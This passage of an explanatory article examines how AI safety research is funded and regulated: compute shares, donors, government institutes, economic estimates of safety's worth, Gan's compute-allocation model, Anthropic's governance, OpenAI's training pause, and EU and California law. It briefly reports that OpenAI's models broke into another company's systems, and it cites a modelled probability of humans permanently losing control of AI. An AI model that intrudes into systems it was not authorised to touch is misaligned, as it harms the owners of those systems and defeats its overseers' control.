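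All of this is far below what some researchers have asked for. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Budgets include salaries and shares of computing don't, but spending on safety salaries would have to be very large to close the gap between 6% of computing and 33% of the budget.

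### Donors and governments

Philanthropists were paying for AI safety research before it had any customers. According to the EA Crux Project, an unsigned wiki whose figures are probably only roughly right, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given the field about $336 million. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has given more than $150 million. Together they have given at least $486 million, most of it over about a decade. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than three days.

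Even a small share of a provider's computing can cost more than donors give to safety. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centres. If it used them only for research and devoted 6% of that research to safety, it would spend $900 million a year on safety. The real figure could be lower, because Anthropic also serves customers from its data centres, or higher, because it also buys computing from other companies.

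Donors can still fund research that is independent of the providers. A researcher whose salary doesn't come from Anthropic or OpenAI can publish results that embarrass either company, and can work on problems that no provider wants to solve.

Governments also pay for some of this work, for much the same reason they pay for disease surveillance. In 2023, Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That was a large sum for a new government team, but it is less than Anthropic now earns in a day. The institute tests leading companies' models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

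### How much would be worth spending?

The economist Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to prevent a catastrophe from AI, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. That amount is more than 100 times what Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend on securing AI in 2026, and more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

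Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, mostly by closing businesses and staying at home, to fight a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or so, which suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

Jones also starts from the value people place on their own lives. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, based partly on how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, eliminating it would be worth $5,000 a year to each person, or nearly 6% of GDP per head.

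That calculation doesn't count future generations, but it depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money could remove. If $5,000 a year per person removed only a tenth of the same risk, it wouldn't be worth spending. Nobody knows how much $300 billion a year would reduce the risk from AI, and there aren't nearly enough safety researchers to spend it on today. But as the comparison with the pandemic suggests, society can also reduce the risk by giving up some of the growth that faster AI development would bring.

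*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a larger number. It estimates that a government that weighed everyone's interests would be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year, forever, in exchange for AI that was certain to be safe. This holds even with estimates of the danger as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is well known for thinking it small. The figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, and nobody can sell complete safety, so 10% shouldn't be read as a budget. The paper's conclusion that society invests far too little in AI safety doesn't depend on a number that high, because present spending is far below even Jones's 1%.

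### Who should give up the computing power?

A government that wanted more safety research could require providers to set aside computing power for it. Gan asks whether that computing power should come from serving customers or from building more capable models. Taking it from customers would make their service slower or more limited, while taking it from capabilities research would delay better models but give safety researchers more time before each new danger appears.

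Gan's model covers the 18 months in which AI would go from writing software by itself to outdoing the best human experts. At first, a provider uses half of its computing to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. In the scenario Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability that humans permanently lose control is 75%. Taking computing from customers, mostly early in the period, lowers this to 51% and leaves them with 11.5% less service than they would have received. If the probability starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

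These probabilities are assumptions of the model, not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The model is more useful for deciding whether computing for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers loses less value, because delaying the finished AI would also delay customers' access to all the computing that research no longer needs. Slowing research becomes the better choice when it uses more than about 64% of a provider's computing. Gan calculates from one leading developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing did not go to serving paying customers. For a company like that, slowing capabilities research loses less value.

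In either case, a regulator would be making customers accept worse service now or wait longer for better models. Gan notes that Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund safety research. Such a tax would apply to every large buyer of chips, so no company could leave the others to fund the research.

### Paying out of conviction

Some people at AI companies think the danger is real and are willing to give up money to reduce it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter asking the US government for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records that more than 1,300 people later signed. Signing requires little sacrifice, and the slowdown the letter requested would also apply to their employers' rivals. But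 AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so employees who care about safety can make it expensive for an employer to neglect it.

Anthropic's founders have more direct power. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that a special class of shares will let them largely run it for as long as they stay. If the founders and employees agree, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board and have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust gains control once enough founders leave, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than for AI safety. The company's willingness to lose money for safety therefore depends heavily on what a few people believe, and outsiders can't do much if those people change their minds.

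Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing at substantial cost, but still finds its safety culture inadequate. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety, so that it sounds more like a normal company. That could be good salesmanship, or it could mean that Anthropic expects its new shareholders to care less about safety than its first ones did.

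According to the EA Crux Project, Anthropic's early money came mainly from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and takes AI risk seriously. Tallinn led the first big investment, which valued the company at $550 million before the new money came in. Mowshowitz writes that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It could easily afford more safety research this year, but its investors expect a return, and presumably few of them invested mainly to make AI safer.

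OpenAI's investors are funding a company that loses a great deal of money. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its losses grew to $12.3 billion. The company announced its August pause in training hours before those figures came out. Sam Altman said, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." The following month, he told Fortune that it would be unwise to go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to 张.

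Waiting is expensive for a company losing that much money, so Altman's decisions are better evidence of conviction than a promise would be. But he may also have had other motives. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had been growing more slowly than Anthropic, so it was an awkward time to raise money from the public.

### What the law requires

A legal duty still applies if a company's owners lose their conviction or sell the company. It also applies to competitors, so a careful provider doesn't fall behind by obeying it.

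Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks from these models, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

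A fine like that changes the calculation in Tsoy's model. Under the Act, a provider that skips tests of whether its model could help build a biological weapon can lose money even if no attack happens and no customer asks for the tests. But the Act doesn't specify how much a provider must spend, so one that does the minimum may comply cheaply.

California's law, SB 53, relies more on publicity. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to follow what they publish, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. The risk of being caught in a lie probably matters more than the penalty to a company that needs banks to trust it. Dean and Larsen want developers to include their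 computing figures in what they publish under SB 53, and eventually to report them under laws with much heavier penalties.

Anthropic supported the state laws but says they aren't enough, because AI is advancing too quickly to rely on disclosure alone (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). One of the five aims in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* is safety as "a universal practice backstopped by law". In a post about its donation to Public First Action, a campaign group, Anthropic calls for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and civil penalties, and says governments should eventually be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

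A provider that already spends money on safety has a commercial reason to want these rules, since they would impose similar costs on its rivals. It can also try to shape the rules to suit itself. Mowshowitz examined Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill, which was stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure passing it would be better than passing nothing.
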